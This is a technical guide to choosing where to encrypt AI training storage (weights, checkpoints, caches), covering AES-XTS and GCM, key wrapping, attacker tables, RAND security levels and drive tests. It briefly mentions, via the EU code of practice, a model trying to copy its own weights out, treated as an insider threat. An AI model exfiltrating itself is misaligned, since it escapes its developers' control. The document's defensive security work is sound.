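# Choosing the encryption layer for AI training storage and caches

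## What a training cluster stores and where it can be encrypted

Encryption at rest means encrypting data while it is stored. Someone who takes the storage medium or copies its contents can't read the data without the key. Organisations that train large AI models use it for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), checkpoints (saved snapshots of a training run) and training data. The weights are usually the most sensitive, because whoever copies them can run the model without having paid to train it.

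Data can be encrypted at several points between the training program and the drive, and the point where this happens is called the encryption layer. Almost every layer uses the same cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), usually with 256-bit keys, so the protection depends mostly on the layer. *Storage Security* (Hibbard, 2023), a guide from the storage industry association SNIA, gives the example of a file server. Encrypting individual files or shares can protect one user's data from another user, but encrypting the underlying drive cannot if it holds files for both.

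### How large weights and checkpoints are

Developers commonly store a finished model's weights as 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB (Vaske, 2026, *Enabling AI Storage Benchmark Evolution at the Pace of AI*), and one with 1 trillion parameters needs 2 TB.

A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone because it must hold everything needed to resume an interrupted training run. According to *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), that means the weights, the optimizer state, the configuration and the random number generator state. Interruptions are routine. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic) had 419 failures in 54 days, according to MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks. Because the accelerators work in step, a single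 failure can stop the whole job, which then restarts from its last checkpoint.

The optimizer accounts for most of the bytes. It is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data, and large runs mostly use one called Adam. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the recent gradients (the corrections that training computes) and another of their squares. Engineers call these averages the first and second moments and hold each as a 32-bit number of 4 bytes. Training also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, because many single corrections are too small to change a 16-bit number at all. Together with the 16-bit weights this makes 14 bytes per parameter:

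| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Adam first moment | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Adam second moment | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | 14 TB |

*FastPersist* (2024) also gives a factor of 14, and the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons lists 912 GB for that size. This looks like the same quantity in binary units, since 980 billion bytes divided by 2<sup>30</sup> is 912.7.

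Checkpoint size per parameter depends on what a team chooses to save. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, save only 12 bytes per parameter. They leave out the 16-bit weights because the loading software can rebuild them by rounding the master copy. Their checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model takes 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB, and everything besides the three large arrays fits into 0.04 GiB. The checkpoint still needs the same protection, because a thief can round the master copy too.

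A thief who wants only to run the model can also ignore most of a checkpoint, because the usable weights are one-seventh of the 14-byte layout. Many teams export these weights as a separate file. The training run in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) saves a full 923 GB checkpoint for resuming and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for serving and evaluation. The weights file is the better target because it is about a quarter of the size and ready to load.

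*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* puts the Llama 3 training dataset at over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about 2 bytes each, or roughly 30 TB. The raw data before preprocessing is often more than 100 times the size of the final dataset, and the total can pass tens of petabytes.

### An example cluster

As an example, a fictional cluster has 1,024 nodes, each a server with its accelerators, and trains a model with 1 trillion parameters. The weights take 2 TB and each checkpoint takes 14 TB. If the nodes share the writing evenly, each writes about 13.7 GB per checkpoint. The operator also keeps a 10 PB archive, which has room for 714 checkpoints.

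The example is hypothetical, but its scale is realistic. The 2025 round of MLPerf Storage, a benchmark for storage systems, included a test that saves and reloads the checkpoint of a 1-trillion-parameter model from 1,024 processes. MLCommons gives the checkpoint's size as 15 TB in one place, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state, and as 18 TB on its *Benchmark Suite Results* page. The parameter count may be rounded, since StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* article, on the September 2026 round, describes the largest model as having 1.25 trillion parameters. The article also reports that the fastest system wrote 877.5 GiB per second for 17.74 seconds, which works out to about 16.7 TB. The example's 14 TB is therefore slightly low. Its cluster, however, is larger than the benchmark's. Each of the benchmark's 1,024 processes represents one accelerator, and that many accelerators would fill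 only 128 nodes of eight.

In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large production training runs on systems made by the storage vendor VAST Data. Lockwood estimated that the models had from 45 billion to over 1 trillion parameters by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, so the survey cannot confirm the factor of 14, but it does show that checkpoints of this size are in daily use. One run, of about 800 billion parameters, sent a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. At that rate the example archive would fill up in 20 days, so an operator who wants a longer history has to delete most checkpoints.

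### The path from accelerator to archive

A checkpoint begins in accelerator memory, where each accelerator holds a slice of the training state. The training software first copies the slices into host memory, the main memory of each node. According to *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026), this copy briefly freezes the accelerators but lets the node's processor take over the slower work of writing afterwards. In Tao and colleagues' system, each process copies its own slices into host memory and labels them with their position in the whole model, so that a later run with a different number of accelerators can reassemble them.

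The node then writes a file. By default, the operating system puts the contents into the page cache, a part of main memory that keeps recently used file data, and transfers them to a drive later. The first drive is often inside the node. *FlashNext-RL* saves its 923 GB checkpoint to a local drive in about 70 seconds, even though the checkpoint is lost if someone replaces the node. Lockwood infers that most large runs similarly write frequent checkpoints to local drives and copy only some of them to shared storage.

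That copy crosses the network to one of two kinds of system. A distributed filesystem presents directories and files, as a laptop does, but spreads them over many servers. An object store keeps whole objects under names, and programs fetch them through a web-style interface, most often the one Amazon introduced as S3. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, Meta saves checkpoints to its own filesystem, Tectonic, and ByteDance uses the open-source filesystem HDFS, while object stores have become widespread because they are easier to enlarge. In either system, the servers write the data to their drives, and the operator later moves the checkpoints worth keeping to the archive. These shared systems can be far larger than the example's 10 PB. *Beyond Throughput* (Zheng, 2025) lists a 100 PB filesystem attached to one supercomputer at Argonne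 National Laboratory.

Reading follows the reverse path and tends to leave more copies behind. NVIDIA (2026) describes AIStore, open-source software that runs as a cache near the accelerators while the original data stays in a cloud object store, possibly in another region. When a job first requests an object, AIStore stores a copy on its own drives and uses that copy for later requests. Nodes can also cache data on a local drive or in memory. Conversion jobs create copies too. The original export step in *FlashNext-RL* collected the complete 16-bit model, 225 GiB, in one machine's host memory before writing it out.

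In the example cluster, a node's 13.7 GB share of a new checkpoint can be in several places at once: accelerator memory, host memory, the page cache, a local drive and the shared store. An intruder could read more or fewer of those copies depending on where along the path the data is encrypted.

### Four places to encrypt

Hibbard traces data from the application down to the drive and marks the points where it can be encrypted. Every component between the application and the encryption point handles plaintext (readable data), while every component beyond it handles only ciphertext (encrypted data). A training cluster has four options for where to encrypt.

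**The drive or disk.** A self-encrypting drive has a controller that encrypts everything it writes and decrypts whatever it reads while the drive is unlocked. The operating system can also encrypt a whole disk or partition in software, which on Linux usually means using the kernel component dm-crypt with the LUKS format. Both methods work below the file system, so any program with permission to read the files gets plaintext, and the encryption mainly protects against people who remove drives.

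**The filesystem or storage service.** A filesystem can encrypt each file or directory under its own key. If it encrypts data on the compute node, the data crosses the network as ciphertext. With server-side encryption, the storage service receives plaintext and then encrypts it, so its operator has to be trustworthy. Network encryption such as TLS does not change this, because the receiving server decrypts the data on arrival.

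At the application layer, the training program can encrypt its slices before it writes them. The page cache, local drive, network, object store and archive then hold only ciphertext, and plaintext remains only in accelerator memory and the program's own host memory. But the program has to obtain and protect keys, and the storage system can no longer shrink the data, because compression and deduplication rely on patterns that ciphertext lacks.

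These layers can be used in any combination. For example, a program can encrypt a checkpoint and save it to a self-encrypting drive without the two layers interfering. But combined layers can still leave data unencrypted at some points. Hibbard describes a case in which the host encrypts the data, the storage system decrypts it for processing, and a later component encrypts it again before it reaches the drive. A rogue storage administrator could take a snapshot while the data is decrypted and read all of it.

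### AES-XTS and AES-GCM

AES transforms exactly 16 bytes at a time. Longer data needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for applying AES repeatedly. Storage systems mostly use one of two modes.

AES-XTS is the usual mode for disks. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, name BitLocker, VeraCrypt, the Linux tool Cryptsetup and the common Opal type of self-encrypting drive among its users. A disk stores data in sectors of fixed size, often 4,096 bytes, which makes 256 blocks of 16 bytes. XTS encrypts block $j$ of sector $s$ with two keys:

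$$C_j = E_{K_1}(P_j \oplus T_j) \oplus T_j, \qquad T_j = E_{K_2}(s) \otimes \alpha^j$$

Here $P_j$ is the plaintext block, $C_j$ is the ciphertext block, $E_K$ is AES encryption under key $K$, and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. The tweak $T_j$ depends on the sector number and the block's position within the sector. Multiplying by $\alpha$, a doubling step that takes little computation, changes the tweak from one block to the next. As a result, two sectors full of zeros encrypt to unrelated ciphertext.

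XTS-AES produces output as long as its input, so 4,096 bytes of data still fit into a 4,096-byte sector, but nothing in the sector can reveal tampering. If someone flips one bit of a stored sector that holds 16-bit weights, decryption turns the affected block into 16 random-looking bytes. This ruins eight weights, leaves the other 255 blocks intact and raises no error. The US standards agency NIST approved the mode for confidentiality only in *Special Publication 800-38E* (2010), and still recommends it for the setting it was designed for, storage devices with no room for extra bytes.

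AES-GCM uses such extra bytes to detect changes. It encrypts a running counter with AES to produce a stream of pseudorandom bytes, combines the stream with the data, and computes a 16-byte tag from the ciphertext and the key. On decryption, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. The same flipped bit would therefore produce an error instead of eight wrong weights. GCM also needs an initialization vector (IV), typically 12 bytes, that differs for every message under the same key. NIST stresses that GCM's security depends strongly on this uniqueness. If an IV repeats, the pseudorandom stream repeats too, and an attacker can cancel it out by combining the two ciphertexts.

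The IV and the tag add 28 bytes per message. A 4,096-byte sector would grow to 4,124 bytes and no longer fit its slot, but a file can grow to hold the extra bytes. If a program splits the example cluster's 14 TB checkpoint into about 13.4 million 1 MiB pieces and encrypts each one separately, this adds 374 MB, less than 0.003 percent of the checkpoint's size.

### Data keys and wrapping keys

Both modes need a secret key, and a large archive needs many. The common arrangement uses two levels of keys. A data key encrypts the data, and a wrapping key encrypts only data keys. The wrapping key usually stays inside a key management service (KMS), which checks each caller's permissions before it unwraps a data key.

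To save a checkpoint in the example cluster, a program obtains a fresh 32-byte data key and encrypts the 14 TB with it. The KMS wraps the data key with AES-GCM, which adds 28 bytes. The program stores the resulting 60 bytes next to the checkpoint and erases the unwrapped key from memory. To load the checkpoint, a program sends the 60 bytes back to the KMS, which returns the data key if it approves the request. Someone who copies both the checkpoint and its wrapped key cannot read the checkpoint unless they can also get the KMS to unwrap the key.

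If each of the 714 archived checkpoints has its own data key, the wrapped keys take up about 43 kB in total. The operator can replace the wrapping key by rewrapping, which means unwrapping the data keys and wrapping them again under the new key, without changing the 10 PB of checkpoints. Replacing the data keys requires re-encryption, so the operator has to read, decrypt, encrypt and rewrite all 10 PB. An operator who loses the only copy of the wrapping key can no longer read any of the checkpoints.

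## Deciding which attackers the encryption must stop

An encryption layer protects data only between the drive and the point where the layer decrypts it. It therefore stops only an attacker who gets the data while it is encrypted and cannot make the system decrypt it. No layer stops an attacker who has also stolen the key.

Suppose a storage server keeps a checkpoint on self-encrypting drives. A thief who removes a drive gets only ciphertext, but an intruder who logs in to the server gets plaintext without needing the key, because the drive decrypts whatever the operating system reads. If the training program had encrypted the checkpoint before writing it, the same login would yield only ciphertext. However, an intruder who took over the training program's own account could request the data key from the KMS, and the request would look like any other.

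General advice often doesn't distinguish attackers who get hold of the drives from attackers who break into the server that reads them. FINOS's *Encryption of AI Data at Rest*, guidance for banks and other financial firms, describes the goal as protecting data even if the storage medium is "physically or logically compromised". Encryption at any layer helps against physical compromise. If "logically" includes a break-in to the server, encryption inside the drives doesn't help, because the drives decrypt the data before the server's software receives it.

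### Which layers stop which attackers

The table below applies the rule to seven attackers in a setup where storage servers hold the drives and compute nodes read files over a network. Software disk encryption runs on the storage servers, and filesystem encryption runs on the compute nodes. "Yes" means the layer keeps the attacker from reading the data.

| Attacker | Self-encrypting drive | Software disk encryption | Server-side encryption | Filesystem encryption on the node | Application-level encryption |
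|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or buyer of a discarded drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technician at a running storage server | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Eavesdropper on the storage network | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Storage administrator or cloud operator | No | No | No | Yes, if the keys are elsewhere | Yes, if the keys are elsewhere |
| Holder of stolen user credentials | No | No | Only if the KMS refuses | Only if the KMS refuses | Only if the KMS refuses |
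| Root on a compute node that is using the weights | No | No | No, but separate keys limit the loss | No, but separate keys limit the loss | No, but separate keys limit the loss |
| Someone who alters or ransoms files | No | No | No | Some filesystems detect changes | AES-GCM detects changes |

Encryption at any layer protects the data on a discarded drive, provided that the key is not on the drive too. A self-encrypting drive also needs an unlocking password, because without one it decrypts its data for anyone who plugs it in. Flaws in the drive's firmware can also defeat its encryption. A thief who takes a whole server may get a machine that unlocks its own disks when it starts.

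**Technicians.** A self-encrypting drive stays unlocked for as long as it has power, so a technician who moves its data cable to another computer without cutting the power may be able to read it. Software disk encryption protects better against this because the key is in the server's main memory, and the drive alone yields only ciphertext. The table entry is "partly" because a skilled attacker can target the memory. *Lest We Remember* (2008) showed that disk encryption keys can be recovered from memory chips after the power is cut. RAND, a US research organisation, cites that paper in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal model weights.

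With application-level encryption, a storage server never has the plaintext or the key, so the technician can't recover the plaintext from its drives or memory. This doesn't protect against a technician at a compute node, which holds plaintext in memory whichever layer the operator chose.

**Eavesdroppers.** Encrypted drives do not protect data on the network, because the server decrypts it before sending it. The usual remedy is to encrypt the connection with TLS. An alternative is to run software disk encryption on the compute node instead of the storage server. Some storage systems present a remote disk to the node as if it were local, so dm-crypt on the node can encrypt each sector before it reaches the network. In this setup, software disk encryption protects against both eavesdroppers and storage administrators, so its "no" for each becomes a "yes".

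**Administrators and cloud operators.** Cloud customers can often control the wrapping key used for server-side encryption, so they can see when the service uses the key and later withdraw permission. The service still handles plaintext at every read and write. Application-level encryption keeps the data from storage staff, but it offers less protection from a cloud company that also runs the KMS or the compute nodes, since the company controls the machines where the program decrypts. An organisation that rents storage and accelerators from the same company has to trust it to some extent.

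Whether encryption stops a thief with stolen credentials depends on what those credentials allow. A token that only opens a storage account doesn't let the thief read files that the application encrypted, because it carries no permission to unwrap the data key. With server-side encryption, the thief can usually get plaintext with the same token, unless the service also checks the caller's permission to use the key. A researcher's full login is much worse, because it lets the thief load any weights the researcher can.

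### Root on a compute node

No choice of storage encryption layer stops root, the administrator account on a Linux machine, from getting the weights that machine is using. The accelerators need unencrypted weights to calculate with, so every storage layer has already decrypted them by the time training or inference begins. Root can read the memory of any ordinary program, replace the program, or copy the data key while the program is using it.

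How the data is divided among keys affects how much other data an intruder with root can read. If every node in the example cluster can read the 10 PB archive and only the drives encrypt it, an intruder with root on one of the 1,024 nodes can copy all 714 checkpoints and any other model stored there. If the application encrypts each model under its own key, the intruder can read only the model that the node's job is allowed to decrypt. If each checkpoint has its own key and the job has unwrapped only the latest checkpoint's key, the intruder can read 14 TB instead of 10 PB.

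This works only if the KMS grants keys to individual jobs. If every node has permission to unwrap every key, an attacker with root can request them all, and separate keys don't help. An intruder who stays on the node can also collect each new key as later jobs request it.

Server-side encryption can set the same boundary if each model has its own wrapping key and the storage service checks who may use it. But if the service authorizes someone by mistake, it sends them plaintext. Filesystem encryption on the node commonly unlocks a directory for the whole machine, so root can also read any directories that an earlier job left unlocked. Application-level encryption avoids both problems, although the program must still clear old keys from its memory.

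Protecting weights in use from root requires confidential computing, in which the processor runs the program in an area of memory that the operating system cannot read. A remote system can check what is running there before it releases a key. Storage encryption is still needed to protect data at rest.

### Altered, deleted and ransomed files

Encryption controls who can read data, but anyone with permission to write to a file can still overwrite or delete it. A ransom gang can encrypt ciphertext as easily as plaintext. To recover, the owner needs backups that cannot be changed from an account the gang has compromised.

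AES-GCM detects a changed file when a program next loads it, which prevents a run from silently resuming with corrupted weights, but it can't restore the original. It also can't detect when an attacker replaces a new checkpoint with a complete older one, including its wrapped key, because every tag will be correct. Detecting this requires a record of the expected version, such as a signed list of file hashes, stored where the attacker can't write.

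Encryption weakens one form of extortion. Many ransomware gangs copy files before locking them and threaten to publish the copies, but the threat fails if they have only ciphertext. However, the keys give them a smaller target, because destroying the example archive's 43 kB of wrapped data keys would make all 10 PB unreadable. The wrapped keys therefore need to be backed up as carefully as the checkpoints, and only a few people should be able to delete the wrapping key.

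### Drives that left the data centre

In 2016 the bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres and hired a moving company to clear them out. According to *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, the movers were supposed to send the equipment to a specialist that would wipe or destroy the data. They soon stopped using the specialist and sold the devices unwiped to another firm, which resold them. The equipment included 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 hard drives.

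The bank found out a year later, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed that he had bought drives at an online auction and could read the bank's data. In June 2021 the bank recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing. The bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022).

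Any of the five layers, even encryption at the drive, would have protected this data. The bank could have destroyed the keys before the drives left the building, so it would not have had to trust the movers.

The arrays had spread each file across several drives. The SEC notes that reading the data in full takes most of an array's drives, in the right order, but this did not keep the customer records on individual drives safe. Spreading files this way protects model weights somewhat better. If the example archive spread every file evenly across 500 drives of 20 TB, each drive would hold 4 GB of the 2 TB weights, or 0.2 percent. RAND doubts that even 1 percent of a model's weights is useful to a thief, but warns that a quarter might be enough in models made up of many specialised parts. A buyer of one archive drive would therefore get little of the model, while a buyer of several hundred might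 get most of it. Even a small piece of training text is readable. A drive from a compute node is more dangerous than one from the archive because it may hold a complete copy of the weights.

In the same case, Morgan Stanley's branches had devices that cached fragments of recently opened documents so that staff did not have to wait for the data centre. The devices could encrypt this data, but the bank did not turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the encryption software meant that the devices encrypted only newly written data and left older fragments readable. The bank later found that 42 of the devices were missing. Node-local caches in a training cluster do much the same job, so an operator who turns on encryption there should erase the existing contents first and check the raw drive for plaintext afterwards.

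Thieves can also take drives from a site that is still in use. Data Center Dynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay*, which relays reporting by The Register, describes the theft of four solid-state drives from SAP's data centre in Walldorf, Germany. Someone had moved the drives to an unsecured building on the site, and a thief took them from there. The investigation found that nobody checked people as they left the data centre. An SAP employee bought one of the drives on eBay and found the personal records of more than 100 colleagues on it. SAP said it had no evidence that anyone had taken confidential customer data or personal information on the drives, which seems inconsistent with what the employee found. The article does not say whether SAP encrypted the drives, but the buyer could evidently read this one, which a locked self-encrypting drive would have prevented.

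### A leaked token and leaked weights

Drive encryption does not stop an attacker who comes in through the storage service. RAND cites a September 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, the size of 19 copies of the example model's weights. The researchers had published a link containing an access token for a cloud storage account, and the token gave access to far more of the account than they meant to share.

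Microsoft's cloud storage encrypts data on the server side by default. The service still decrypted the files for anyone with the link, because it accepted the token as proof of permission. Application-level encryption would have given visitors only ciphertext, but only if the keys were stored outside the exposed account. A storage service that also checked each caller's right to use the key might also have refused their requests.

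Leaks of model weights have mostly involved people who were allowed to have them. According to RAND, at least one leading model has leaked beyond recovery, and possibly two. The two are Meta's language model LLaMA, in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, who needed them in readable form to run the model, so no encryption layer could have stopped one of them from passing on a copy. Meta could have prevented this by letting the researchers use the model without giving them the file.

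### RAND's five security levels

In the same report, RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the main measures each level adds for stored weights.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks |
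| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | At least 256-bit encryption, keys in a key management system, weights on servers only |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations, dedicated machines, no direct read access even for authorised users |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on output rate built into hardware, confidential computing |
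| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with no alternative way to recover keys |

These levels rank attackers by their resources, whereas the table of seven attackers sorts them by where they reach the data. An operator needs both. An amateur and an intelligence agency can each buy a discarded drive, and strong encryption should stop both. But the agency is far more likely to get a key out of the memory of a running storage server.

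SL2 is the last level at which RAND raises the required encryption strength. At this level, RAND also asks that decryption keys require authentication, "ensuring cryptographic protection beyond just programmatic access control". That seems to call for more than a drive that unlocks at startup and then serves every program on the machine, although RAND does not prescribe a layer. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level.

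From SL3 on, most of the measures added for weights deal with people and programs that can already get plaintext. This fits the decryption-point rule, since stronger encryption doesn't stop them. RAND suggests letting researchers work with the weights but limiting how much data can come out. For example, each researcher could run any code on a secured server but take away no more than 1 GB of output a month, and there could be a cap of perhaps 50 such accounts. RAND advises assuming that a thief would copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. A 4-bit copy of the example model is 500 GB, so one researcher would need almost 42 years to take it out, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights per year, which would prevent this.

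RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Stacked layers of encryption may not count as independent. If a self-encrypting drive and server-side encryption both decrypt data for the same stolen login, they form a single barrier against whoever stole it.

The higher levels were ambitious when RAND proposed them. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 require, and some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

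### Other guidance on encrypting weights

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is a later, more general list of controls. It recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices. It links each control to standard threat categories such as "Model Theft", but not to types of attacker. The guide's full table of controls gives model theft as the threat for encryption, badge systems and network restrictions alike, so a reader can't tell which attackers each control would stop. An operator could follow the advice on hardware-based encryption by buying self-encrypting drives and still have no protection from a storage administrator.

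The full table also lists hardware-based encryption as preventing tampering. This overstates the protection if the hardware uses AES-XTS, which decrypts altered data without raising an error. Checking weights with hashes and digital signatures, a separate control in the same table, is a better defence.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its security measures, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to the most advanced models on the EU market. Developers who sign the code must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders not backed by a state. The code also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. Under the decryption-point rule, such a model is like a thief with stolen credentials, because it can use whatever access its job has.

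For unreleased models, the code calls for "ensuring model parameters are always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". The encryption must have at least 256-bit security, and the keys should be on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that protects keys inside one computer. The code also calls for parameters to be "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory". This matters most for node-local caches. A job that decrypts a checkpoint and saves the plaintext on the node's drive for faster loading would break the rule, unless the operator could argue that encryption on that drive meets the same objective. The code adds confidential computing, "as appropriate", to protect against attackers on the machine itself.

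Signatories can use other measures if those achieve the same objectives. A KMS that serves all 1,024 nodes of the example cluster might qualify as an alternative to keeping keys on each node's TPM, but the developer would have to justify the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office. The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

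CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Developers must still comply with the EU AI Act, the law behind the code, but they can show that they do so in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or ordering a model's recall.

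## Encrypting at the drive: self-encrypting drives and software disk encryption

Drive-level encryption is the easiest kind to adopt, because the training program, the filesystem and the file formats don't have to change. It protects against people who get hold of a drive, such as the buyers of Morgan Stanley's old disks. Self-encrypting drives and software disk encryption both normally use AES-XTS, but while the machine runs, a self-encrypting drive keeps the data key inside the drive, whereas software encryption keeps it in the server's main memory.

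### How a self-encrypting drive works

A self-encrypting drive has an AES circuit in its controller, between the host connection and the storage medium. The drive generates its own data key, never releases it, and uses it to encrypt every sector, even if nobody has set a password. Setting a password later doesn't mean waiting for the drive to encrypt anything, because the data is already encrypted and the password only restricts access to the key.

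Most of these drives follow specifications from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards body. Opal is the usual one for laptops and desktops. For data centres, Hibbard lists Ruby, which is a reduced version of Opal, and Enterprise, which allows many more separately locked areas. Pyrite, another relative of Opal, has passwords but does not require encryption, so a thief who reads the drive's chips directly may find plaintext.

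To set up an Opal drive, the owner first sets an administrator password, then defines a locking range, a continuous stretch of sectors with its own data key and list of users. Opal drives must support at least eight such ranges, besides a global range that covers the remaining sectors. With locking turned on, the drive locks its ranges whenever it loses power. At the next start, the host sends a password, and the drive recovers the data key and decrypts whatever the host reads until the power goes off again.

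In a sound design, nobody can recover the data key without the password. Buyers can't easily check whether a drive works this way. In *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives*, Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026) found no public documentation of how any of the drives they tested processes its password.

An owner who loses the passwords can still reuse the drive, but the data on it is lost. Anyone can reset the drive to its factory state by sending it the PSID, a code on its label, which also destroys the data keys. The PSID can't unlock anything, but someone with remote access to the server and a photograph of the label could use it to wipe the drive. Such photographs are easy to find online.

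Destroying the key is also a fast way to erase a drive before it leaves the building. On command, the drive replaces its data key, which makes the old ciphertext unreadable. Overwriting one of the example archive's 20 TB drives instead would take 22 hours at 250 MB per second.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27040 accepts this method, known as cryptographic erase, under conditions that Hibbard sets out. The drive must have encrypted all the data before storing it, with at least 128-bit strength and a sufficiently random key. No copy of the key may survive, because a backup of the data key elsewhere would leave the data recoverable. Destroying a wrapping key is enough if the data key exists only in wrapped form.

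### Passwords, automatic unlocking and power

A drive without a password can be read on any computer. The first person or program to set a password also controls the drive, so ransomware could set one and lock the owner out. A TCG feature called Block SID prevents this after startup, but the owner usually has to turn it on in the server's firmware settings.

A cluster can't depend on people typing passwords. If a power cut stops all 1,024 nodes of the example cluster, some automatic system has to unlock at least 1,024 drives when they restart. The protection then depends on where that system keeps the passwords:

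- If a node stores the password unencrypted on its boot drive, a thief who takes both drives can read everything.
- If the password is in the node's TPM, stolen drives are useless without that chip, but a thief who takes the whole server has both.
- If the password comes from a key server elsewhere on the network, a stolen node can't reach it.

Hibbard describes a version of the last arrangement in which a key manager sends a master key to a storage controller, and the controller derives the passwords for all its drives. Nobody can read the drives while the key manager is unavailable, so the operator needs at least two key servers. Neither server should store its own keys on a drive that it has to unlock.

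According to Hibbard, the TCG specifications cover only one threat, in which someone removes the drive, cutting its power, and later tries to read it. Even a good password does not stop a technician who moves a running drive's data cable without cutting the power.

The password may also be in the host's memory, where Linux and other operating systems keep it so that they can unlock the drive after the computer sleeps. An attacker who copies the memory of a sleeping machine can recover it. Servers seldom sleep, but storing the password this way weakens the main argument for self-encrypting drives, that their keys stay out of host memory. Brož and colleagues cite several analyses that found these drives had no security advantage over software encryption.

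### How dm-crypt and LUKS work

Software disk encryption does the same work on the server's processor. On Linux, dm-crypt presents a virtual disk to the filesystem. When the filesystem writes a sector, dm-crypt encrypts it and passes the ciphertext to the real drive. When the filesystem reads a sector, dm-crypt decrypts it. The drive needs no special features and never handles plaintext.

The LUKS format puts a header at the start of the disk that describes the encryption and stores encrypted copies of the data key, known in LUKS as the volume key. Each copy is in its own keyslot, encrypted under a different passphrase or key file, so an administrator can replace a passphrase without re-encrypting the disk.

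To open the disk, the cryptsetup program runs the passphrase through a function designed to use a lot of memory, which makes mass guessing harder. The result decrypts the volume key stored in a keyslot, and cryptsetup passes that key to dm-crypt in the kernel. LUKS2, the current version of LUKS, can also get the unlocking secret from a TPM or another external system.

The volume key stays in main memory while the disk is open, so root on the server can copy it. A stolen volume key is more useful than a stolen drive password because it decrypts any copy of the disk's ciphertext, including old backups, while the password works only with the drive itself.

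Erasing a LUKS disk by destroying its key takes more care. The operator has to wipe every keyslot, but a solid-state drive may keep old copies of overwritten sectors in spare areas that the operating system can't reach. Anyone who recovers an old header, or has a backup of one, can open the disk with a passphrase that was valid for that header.

Software encryption also needs a processor that can keep up with the drive. Brož and colleagues note that it can match the speed of drives on the older SATA connection but is a significant bottleneck for fast NVMe drives, which connect directly to the server's PCI Express bus.

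### What tests of real drives found

The best-known attack on self-encrypting drives appears in *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), for which Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of several consumer models. In some of them, the data key did not depend on the password. The firmware checked the password before using the key, but it could have used the key without the password, so an attacker who altered the firmware could skip the check and read everything. Manufacturers never fixed some of the vulnerable drives from that period and told owners to use software encryption instead.

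The July 2026 study by Brož and colleagues covers a broader range of drives but tests them less deeply. The team collected 54 solid-state drives that were supposed to support Opal, then excluded four duplicates and 12 that turned out to be Pyrite drives, a type they have repeatedly seen sold as hardware encryption. They treated the remaining 38 as black boxes, sending documented commands and examining the responses without opening the drives or their firmware.

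Opal gives no access to the ciphertext, so the team looked for encryption errors indirectly. They created a 100 MB locking range, filled it with identical bytes, had the drive change its data key and read the range again, which made the drive decrypt the old ciphertext with the wrong key. The result looks random if every sector has its own tweak, as AES-XTS requires. If two sectors share a tweak, their ciphertexts are identical and the wrong key decrypts both to the same garbage.

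The test could judge only 20 of the 38 drives, because 15 returned only zeros after the key change and three couldn't create the range. Five of those 20 produced repeating patterns. On two drives made for Lenovo, every sector seemed to have the same tweak. A Samsung drive repeated patterns within groups of 16 sectors. Two SanDisk drives reused the tweaks from the first half of each 4,096-byte sector in the second half.

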